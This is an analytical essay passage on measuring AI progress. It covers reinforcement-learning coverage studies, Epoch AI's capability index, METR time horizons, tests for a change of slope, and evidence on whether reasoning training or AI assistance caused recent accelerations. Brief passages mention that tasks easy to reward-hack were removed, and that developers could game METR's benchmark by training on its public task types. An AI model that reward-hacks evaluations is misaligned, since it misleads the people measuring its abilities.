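Cheng and colleagues also trained both models to imitate 40,000 worked mathematics solutions, and this supervised fine-tuning transferred less well than reinforcement learning. Qwen scored 63.0% on the 2024 AIME, well above either reinforcement-learning version, but got worse at ten of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Gemma got worse at all 14.

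### Why reliability can be enough

The dispute over whether training adds abilities matters less for the pace of progress than it may seem. A model that completes a task once in 1,000 attempts is useful only to someone who can afford 1,000 attempts and recognise the one that worked. If each attempt cost 10 cents, a success would cost $100 on average, compared with about 11 cents for a model that succeeds 90% of the time.

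Reliability also compounds over long tasks. If a task requires getting 20 steps right, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing the task from 12% to 82%. A model could therefore start finishing much longer tasks without learning any new kind of step.

There is still room for gains of this sort. Yue and colleagues measure this room as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1, and it remained large for all six training algorithms they tested. In Cheng and colleagues' results, the difference is more than 40 points for Qwen on the 2024 AIME, although lucky guesses probably inflate it.

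Attackers who can test exploits automatically can already use a model's rare successes if they can pay for enough attempts. Training that makes those successes common makes the attack cheaper and opens it to people who can't test exploits automatically.

### The dispute over generalization

The pace of AI progress depends heavily on whether developers have to train each useful skill separately. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of Patel and AJ) argued that they do. He said AI developers were paying a whole industry to build environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this effort would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI was not imminent if they weren't.

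He illustrated the problem with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a particular kind of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do this, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and every job contains many such small tasks. People are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each one.

The spending on environments is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A developer might train a common skill directly because that is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately for each customer, even if the model could learn it on the job. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but says most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had raised a similar worry a month earlier. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he called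 language models' generalization "inadequate" and suspected that reinforcement learning or poorly chosen data was the cause.

People who work on the training gave mixed answers in 2026 about whether skills transfer. Scale AI executive Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz in February that there was proof of some generalization, "but there are fundamental limitations". He added that developers' models were diverging as some companies focused on coding and others on business customers, which is what one would expect if skills transferred poorly. However, Scale AI sells training environments and would sell fewer if skills transferred well.

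In September, Patel (2026) questioned three researchers from smaller AI companies in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. One was Beren Millidge of Zyphra, whom Patel had quoted in support of his December argument. Millidge still thought that if AI disappointed over the next decade, the most likely reason would be that models excelled at everything in a benchmark or training environment but were weak elsewhere. But he considered that outcome unlikely, because researchers already saw reinforcement learning generalize in practice. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a repeating cycle in which a new model amazes people and then "starts to feel dumb after a month or so".

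*我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news summary of the conversation by 张, gives more detail about the training. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, and that averaging over dozens of tasks makes progress look smooth. He also saw models extend their skills to longer tasks. Millidge estimated that mid-training, which comes before reinforcement learning, brings a model about 80% of the way to its final state. Schulman said trained models reuse the same themes and character names in stories, a loss of variety much like the one Cheng and colleagues measured in problem-solving strategies.

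These remarks are informal, but they fit the experiments fairly well. A success rate of 0.5% means that the model could already do the task, and mid-training may supply many of the strategies that reinforcement learning later favours. The experiments and remarks don't support the claim that nothing transfers, but they also don't show a model learning an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person does. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* similarly argues that artificial data works well for tasks with checkable answers, but that learning from few examples will probably need new methods.

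### Small open models and leading systems

The largest models in these coverage experiments have 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero's base model has 671 billion. Cheng and colleagues used 200 training steps for their main comparison, and DeepSeek used 10,400. Model size may especially affect lost coverage. ProRL's small models lost 6% to 7% of the questions that their starting model could solve, while the 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1%. But the two groups also differed in data and training methods, so the trend may not continue.

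Most of the experiments also trained models to write a single answer to a mathematics or programming problem. Leading developers train agents that use tools over many steps, and each tool result can give a model information it couldn't have produced alone. Yue and colleagues suggest this kind of training and larger training runs as ways to overcome the limits they found.

Outsiders can't run this comparison on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 because they can't sample the base models. New mathematical proofs show what a finished system can do, but not how often its base model would have found the same argument. A developer could measure this by giving both versions the same large number of attempts at problems written after pretraining ended, and counting only proofs that Lean accepts.

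## Measuring the pace and finding a change of slope

The best models usually saturate a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A test that separated GPT-4 from its rivals in 2023 is too easy to measure Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-4 would score close to zero on today's hard tests. To measure pace over several years, researchers need a scale that can compare models even when no single test can measure them all. Epoch AI builds the scale for its index, the ECI, by linking benchmarks to each other, and METR builds one by timing how long people take to do the tasks.

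### How the ECI links benchmarks

Exam boards compare students who sat different papers with a method called item response theory, and the ECI applies the same idea to AI models. A program estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, looking for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The expected score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ is

$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

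where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_j$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI used the same formula for single questions when it built a mathematics index for its April 2026 report.

Suppose $a_j$ is 1 for two tests. On the older test, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, so the formula puts B about 2 units of ability above A. On a newer, harder test, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is about 2 units above B. C is therefore about 4 units above A, even though the two never took the same test. Epoch AI then converts these units into ECI points.

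The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B's developer had trained it specifically for the older test, B would look too far above A, and so would C and every later model linked through B. The real index has many more links, but few for early models. In Epoch AI's December 2025 edition, the 90% interval for GPT-4 ran from 115 to 133, nearly as wide as the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Scores also move when Epoch AI changes the data. Meta's Llama 3-70B scored 119.1 in that edition and 122.6 in the September 2026 edition.

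Anthropic computes its own version of the index from internal benchmarks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that, on this version, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of spring 2026 looked like six months of progress in two months. After outsiders converted the score to Epoch AI's scale, the same model looked roughly on trend. Both readings came from the same Anthropic scores, so whether a model looks ahead of schedule can depend on which models it is compared with and on a rough conversion.

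### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives its tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, to people with relevant skills and records how long they take. If a task has no usable timings, METR's staff estimate its length. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is always the time it takes a human, so a model may finish a "two-hour task" in minutes. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work unsupervised for two hours.

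For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply $P$ falls as $t$ grows. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h/4^{1/\beta}$, so a model with a small $\beta$ has an 80% horizon far below its 50% one. Todd gives 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, though METR later corrected a modelling error and lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours. With Todd's numbers, $\beta$ is about 0.53.

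The same curve would put the model's 95% horizon at three minutes and its 99% horizon at eight seconds. Those two values depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on anything METR measured, since a few faulty short tasks could produce them. Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, which is a fair complaint for work where mistakes have serious consequences.

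The errors are large even at 50% success. METR (2026) puts them at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. It is similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, because models are poor at processing images. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

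### Testing for a bend in the record scores

The easiest way to calculate a rate is to draw a line between two models, but the result depends on which two. Epoch AI gives these scores in its September 2026 edition:

| From | To | Gain | Days | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126.2, March 2023) | GPT-4o (128.8, May 2024) | 2.6 | 426 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | o1 (142.7, December 2024) | 13.9 | 218 | 23 |
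| o1 | GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) | 7.3 | 233 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 21.2 | 451 | 17 |

The measured pace is 17 points a year starting from GPT-4o but 11 starting from o1, because the first figure includes the sudden rise that came with o1. Uncertainty in o1's score alone allows anything from 10 to 14 points a year between o1 and GPT-5, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for that score runs from 140.9 to 143.7.

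A better method uses every record. Epoch AI's table contains 18 models that set an overall record between March 2023 and June 2026, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The next table compares four ways of fitting them by least squares, which chooses the lines that minimise the sum of the squared errors:

| Fit | Points a year before | Points a year after | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 13.6 | 13.6 | 167 |
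| Two lines that meet on 8 April 2024 | 2.1 | 16.0 | 34 |
| Two lines that meet on 12 September 2024 | 7.4 | 16.8 | 91 |
| Two separate lines, split on 12 September 2024 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 19 |

More flexible fits always have smaller errors, so a fair comparison has to penalise flexibility. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), for which lower is better, is a common way to do this. It equals $n\ln(\text{SSE}/n)+2k$ for $n$ data points, a sum of squared errors SSE and $k$ adjustable numbers. Counting the break date as an adjustable number, the AIC is 44 for the single line, 19 for the lines that meet in April and 11 for the separate lines. These differences somewhat overstate the evidence, because record scores can only rise and their errors aren't independent.

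Varying the date shows that 12 September 2024, when o1-preview was released, is a poor place for a bend in the trend but the best place for a jump. Two lines that must meet can't include a jump, so they can fit the higher level after September only if the steeper rise starts earlier. This moves the estimated break back into the spring. An April break date is therefore weak evidence that anything changed in April.

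Dropping single models is a harsher test. Leaving out GPT-4 raises the slope before September 2024 from 2.3 to 11.5 points a year, not far below the 14.2 afterwards, and reduces the jump from eight points to five. The new early slope is unreliable because it rests on four models released within four months, but much of the apparent change in slope clearly depends on GPT-4, which was far ahead of its time. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that no model since has led the index for much more than three months. The records after March 2023 therefore support a jump more firmly than a lasting change of slope.

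### Epoch AI's estimates

The analysis that dated the change to April 2024 depended less on GPT-4 because Epoch AI added older models, extending the index back to December 2021. It used 149 models, 17 of which set records. Epoch AI tried 5,000 break dates, fitting two lines that met at each date, and kept the date with the smallest errors. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an increase of about 90%. The slope before the break is much higher than 2.1 because the added models improved quickly up to GPT-4.

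The AIC was 48.8 for one line and 43.6 for two, which is a clear advantage for two lines but a much smaller one than on the shorter series. Epoch AI also resampled its data 2,000 times, drawing models at random with replacement. The two-line fit had the better AIC in 90% of the samples, and it was better in about 80% by a second criterion that penalizes flexibility more heavily. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the break date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. An acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain, and the estimate that the slope "nearly doubled" is in the middle of a wide range.

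Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons, with a break in October 2024. The two measures bend in the same year, but they are only partly independent, because both rely on tasks that a computer can score and developers train for such tasks. If that training raised scores more than it raised general ability, it would bend both curves and make general ability seem to improve faster than it did.

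In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI dropped the requirement that the lines meet and compared more curves, eight in all, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the records up to some date, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more record and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve that fits the past closely but forecasts badly. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out any one model would change which curve predicted best. Several accelerating curves did almost as well as the pair of separate lines, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

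More frequent releases could also create a false acceleration, because they put more record-setting models into the recent part of the data. The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and the publication of its article, with a median lead of about seven weeks. To check for this effect, Epoch AI repeated the analysis on daily values interpolated between records, and its main conclusions held.

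Only the measure from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. However, this measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a moderate change of slope.

In the September 2026 update that gave the rates of 14 and 6 points a year, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 on the day o1-preview was released, and the line for other models was at about 132.6. This jump of nearly five points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The line for other models includes models released as late as February 2025, such as GPT-4.5, so it depends less on the slow year after GPT-4 than a fit to overall records does.

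The faster line has passed one small test. Epoch AI fitted it to records up to June 2026, and it predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166. Companies' own figures are a little higher. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic reported a much larger speed-up on that company's version. Globaia notes, however, that METR's figure includes newer, unreleased models, which Epoch AI's public records leave out.

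### Doubling times and their starting dates

A doubling time of $d$ days means that a time horizon grows in one year by a factor of

$$2^{365/d}$$

| Doubling time | Data | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Close to METR's original estimate of seven months | 3.4-fold |
| 131 days | Current tasks, models since 2023 | 6.9-fold |
| 109 days | Earlier tasks, models since 2024 | 10-fold |
| 89 days | Current tasks, models since 2024 | 17-fold |

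Because the doubling time $d$ is in the exponent, a small change in it matters more when it is already short. Cutting 20 days from a doubling time of 207 days raises the yearly growth factor from 3.4 to 3.9, but cutting 20 days from 109 raises it from 10 to 17. *METR Time Horizons* puts the current pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, which is more cautious than the factor of 17 implied by the 89-day figure.

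The estimates are shorter with a later starting date because growth has been faster in recent years, and a line that begins in 2019 averages the slow years with the fast ones. A later start also leaves fewer models. An early estimate of the speed-up used only six, so one unusual release could noticeably change the result. The 89-day figure may describe the recent past best, but it is also the most sensitive to chance.

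The measured pace depends on the tasks as well as the models. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, removed some that were confusing or easy to reward-hack, and moved its tests to new software. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 137 to 214 minutes. The two models came out 877 days apart, so the doubling time between them dropped from 187 days to 148, although neither model had changed. Part of the faster trend therefore comes from better measurement of the same progress.

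### Where METR's tasks run out

To locate the 50% point of the logistic curve, METR needs tasks near that length, including some that the model fails. It had few such tasks for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its measured rate on five tasks has a standard error of 22 percentage points. METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about eight months of progress at 89 days per doubling, so the result is compatible with both a pause and a sharp acceleration. METR treats readings above 16 hours as unreliable.

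In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the latest apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for tasks of 16 hours to five days. Such tasks are expensive to make because METR would have to pay skilled people for days to time each one.

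The 80% horizon is shorter, so it stays within the range of the tasks for longer. Before METR published its result for Mythos, Todd called this a key number to watch and estimated from the Anthropic index that it would be about six hours. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam later reproduced a chart that put it at four hours. That is still four times Todd's figure for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two months before Mythos. The result suggests some acceleration on programming tasks, though it comes from a single model.

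Developers could also raise the horizon without a matching gain in general ability. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only a small number of tasks lasting a few hours, that their descriptions were public, and that most were security puzzles or machine-learning exercises. A developer that bought training data for those two subjects would raise its measured horizon considerably. On the other hand, METR does not run models inside Claude Code or Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming products, so its tests may miss progress from better software around the model.

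### Success rates on OpenAI's own research work

Company records of real work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

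METR's logistic curve can turn these four percentages into rough horizons. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale), then:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, so the curve became flatter as it shifted to the right. The 80% figures are especially weak because the calculation uses only two points for each month and extends the curve far below both. Still, the same results can support very different accounts of the pace, depending on the success rate an analyst chooses.

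Success rates also vary widely by the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports August to October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

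OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks throughout the year. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of requests and coding makes up the rest, the average success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also lower the success rate, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them vaguer and harder problems. OpenAI's figures are therefore good evidence of what agents now do in its laboratory, but weaker evidence of how fast the models improved.

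### Naam's case against benchmark horizons

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that AI agents perform far worse on real work at AI companies than on benchmarks. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. Naam compares these estimates with horizons predicted from ECI scores, using the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google. The original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid AI progress, overestimates the length of real tasks agents can complete by more than a hundredfold.

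His explanation is that benchmarks have to use tasks a computer can score, which favours tidy problems with clear answers. METR acknowledges much of this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real work. They are scored automatically, involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, set loose limits on resources and rarely include situations where a mistake has serious consequences. Naam credits METR with working on the problem and mentions a new report on its benchmarks, which METR released on the day his essay appeared in November 2026.

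Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer who is new to the problem would take, and Naam says an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's time estimates assume the speed of its own specialists, this difference alone could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam acknowledges that METR and AI 2027 had expected a gap between benchmarks and real work, but he considers the gap he found much larger than they expected.

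A constant gap would also delay progress in real work without slowing it. If each doubling of the horizon adds five points to the index, and the index rises 14 points a year, horizons double about every 130 days. A 33-fold shortfall is about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by less than two years. Naam accepts that exponential growth quickly overcomes such differences, so he puts more weight on a second claim, that the gap is widening because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or AI 2027 would predict.

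If that claim held up, benchmarks would overstate the pace of useful progress as well as its level. The evidence is still thin. It covers about five months at one company, during which the mix of tasks may have changed, and it uses the 80% threshold. The rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates also gives slow growth at 80%, but a doubling every five months at 50%. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show a trend.

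Unaided success is also a strict standard for usefulness. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' four-to-eight-hour tasks, yet the same researchers kept giving agents more work. In a small OpenAI survey reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a model from 2024. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher many hours if its failures are easy to spot. But it can't safely replace the researcher, and forecasts that treat a 16-hour benchmark horizon as two days of dependable work will be wrong.

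## Deciding how much of the change reasoning training caused

GPT-5 led Epoch AI's index with a score of 150 in August 2025. When o1-preview came out eleven months earlier, the trend line for models without reasoning training stood at about 132.6. At 6 points a year, that line would have reached 138 by GPT-5's release. The old trend therefore accounts for about 5 of the roughly 17 points between the line's starting level and GPT-5's score. The other 12 are a rough upper estimate of what reasoning training added in its first year.

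The true figure is probably lower because developers were also letting models reason for longer and buying worked solutions from experts when they introduced reasoning training. If reinforcement learning had failed, they would have spent the money on something else, perhaps bigger pretraining runs, so progress might still have been faster than the old trend of 6 points a year.

### What the rival causes predict

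If reasoning training caused the change, each developer's scores should jump when that developer adopts it, especially on tasks with checkable answers. A trained model should also beat its own base model when both use the same number of tokens. The other candidates predict different patterns:

| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Data that would separate it from reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs | Gains in most subjects, arriving with each big new base model | Pretraining compute and base-model scores |
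| Better pretraining data and methods | Better base models for the same compute | Base models' prediction errors, compared at equal compute |
| Mid-training | Most of the gain is there before reinforcement learning begins | Scores after every training stage |
| More inference compute | The gain shrinks when old and new models use equally many tokens | Scores at matched token budgets |
| More expert-written tasks | Gains concentrated in the subjects the developer paid for | Spending by subject, and scores in subjects without such tasks |
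| AI speeding up research | Gains begin after AI tools become useful and grow as the tools improve | Research results from teams with and without AI help |

The effect of expert-written tasks is hard to separate out because developers use them in both mid-training and reinforcement learning. Dwarkesh Podcast quotes Beren Millidge of Zyphra, who says developers spend "billions of dollars" on having PhDs, doctors and other specialists write questions, answers and reasoning aimed at particular abilities. He compares this to expert systems, older AI programs that followed rules supplied by specialists. If he is right, some of the gain came from buying better material, and a developer might have got part of that gain through ordinary fine-tuning.

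Millidge later estimated that mid-training brings a model about 80% of the way to its final state. Reinforcement learning may still account for more than the remaining fifth, because mid-training data can include chains of thought from an earlier reasoning model, which pass on the effect of that model's reasoning training. Worked solutions by human experts would be a separate cause of improvement. Fine-tuning can pass on the effect of reasoning training too. With DeepSeek's R1, fine-tuning on 800,000 examples covered 97% of the distance between the base model's AIME score and R1's, but most of those examples came from a model that already had reasoning training, without which there would have been much less worth imitating.

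### The change in 2024

AI help with research came too late to explain a change in 2024. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. The tools of 2024 were much weaker, and engineering is only one part of research.

The order in which developers adopted reasoning training better fits the idea that it caused the change. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models begins with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1. No other developer appears on it until 31 March 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o1 by two points. A cause that affected the whole industry at once, such as cheaper chips, would not obviously have kept the first adopter ahead for 200 days. But OpenAI had also led for a year with GPT-4, so its lead may partly reflect other strengths.

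Comparing models with the same base removes all differences in pretraining. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base, and R1 is much better at mathematics. For a long time, the only equivalent evidence for OpenAI's models was SemiAnalysis's claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures that make this claim more credible.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

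OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's base models since GPT-3.5 predict text kept out of their training data. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the model's probability for token $x_t$ given all the tokens before it. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

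Pachocki lists as a drawback that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower perplexity, although it greatly improves what a model can do. This helps separate causes, because if capabilities rise while the base model's perplexity stays flat, the improvement probably came from something other than pretraining.

That seems to have happened at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, except for the larger GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 had far more pretraining than GPT-4 but still belonged to the slower trend, which had reached only about 135 when the model came out. By then, o1 had already scored 142.7 without the bigger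 pretraining run.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi passes on a concern that the early part of the graph may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and an equally good model's log-perplexity rises from 0.91 to 1.01. Pretraining could therefore have improved between the two models even if the line is flat. The test text is also OpenAI's own code, so the results may not reflect progress on other subjects. Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

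Even so, better pretraining is unlikely to explain most of the 12 points, at least for OpenAI. Reasoning training, together with the longer thinking it made worthwhile, is the best-supported explanation. How much each contributed is much less certain, since Ord compared two Claude models and attributed most of the gain to longer thinking. Mid-training and expert-written tasks also contributed an unknown amount, and we can't separate their effects from those of reinforcement learning in OpenAI's series.

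The same reasoning leads to a different answer for 2026. By September the gap between Epoch AI's two trend lines had grown to about 21 points, but perplexity was also falling steeply, starting with GPT-5.3 on thezvi's reading. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI assistance. Pachocki writes that the model behind OpenAI's recent mathematical results began producing them after it was upgraded to a base model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. thezvi objects that many things were improving at once, so the lower perplexity may not have caused the mathematical jump. Whoever is right, it would be a mistake to credit reasoning training with all 21 points.

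Microsoft has shown that other developers can use the measure. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Comparable figures for Claude would help explain Anthropic's recent acceleration.

### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data. According to thezvi, its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and records of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and interviewed about 15 staff members. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the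 true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, an estimate METR calls very uncertain. The 80% applies to the increase in the rate of progress. If Anthropic's old rate is 1, the increase is 0.9, and AI assistance accounts for about 0.72. Without AI help, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

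METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This rules out the simplest rival explanation, but changes in how Anthropic used its compute could still explain it. A developer's total compute can grow at a constant rate while the developer moves more of it into a productive kind of training or concentrates it in one very large model.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind the 80%. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the exact causes would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI contributed.

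The evidence that remains public is weaker. The Indian Express reported that users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these estimates very little weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

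Counting code avoids self-reports but has other problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as it had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, infers from this that coding agents at least doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Doubling researchers' output also may not double the pace of progress, because experiments need computing power. In a standard economic formula that gives labour and compute equal weight, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so doubling labour alone yields about 1.4 times the progress.

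OpenAI's records have a similar problem. Experiments per active researcher reached a new high in August 2026 as use of its coding agents grew, but OpenAI notes that available compute had also grown significantly.

### Did reasoning training reach Anthropic late?

The blogger nostalgebraist instead suggests that each developer's rate doubled only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in 2025, so Anthropic's doubling may reflect a later start on reasoning training.

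Scores across the whole industry are compatible with this. The record score on Epoch AI's scale has risen steadily since o1, and GPT-6 Astra scored within a point of the forecast. If AI assistance had doubled every developer's pace in late 2025, the record should have started rising faster again. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Ramez Naam converted its score to Epoch AI's scale and concluded that Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. thezvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether this comparison meant much. thezvi accepts it but argues that it is fairer to look at the trend among Claude models alone, because any weakness that had kept earlier Claude scores down should have affected Mythos too.

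METR warns that Anthropic may have been catching up after unusually low growth from 2023 to 2025, which would make its recent rate look more exceptional than it is. But Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors) that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested this explanation on public data. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but came away convinced of it.

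Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the change of rate that METR found. OpenAI's scores, by contrast, jumped with its first reasoning models. The late-arrival reading therefore holds only if Anthropic did not use reinforcement learning heavily until late 2025. Monthly figures for Anthropic's reinforcement-learning compute would show whether that is true.

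The timing also makes it doubtful that AI assistance started the acceleration. Rodriguez points out that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But a new model takes months to design and train, so help that became available in October could hardly have improved the models released that autumn. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic said that human research produced the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Its 80% figure is for October 2026, and AI's share over the whole year must have been lower. If that share rose steadily from zero to 80% while the acceleration stayed constant, AI assistance produced 40% of the year's extra progress.

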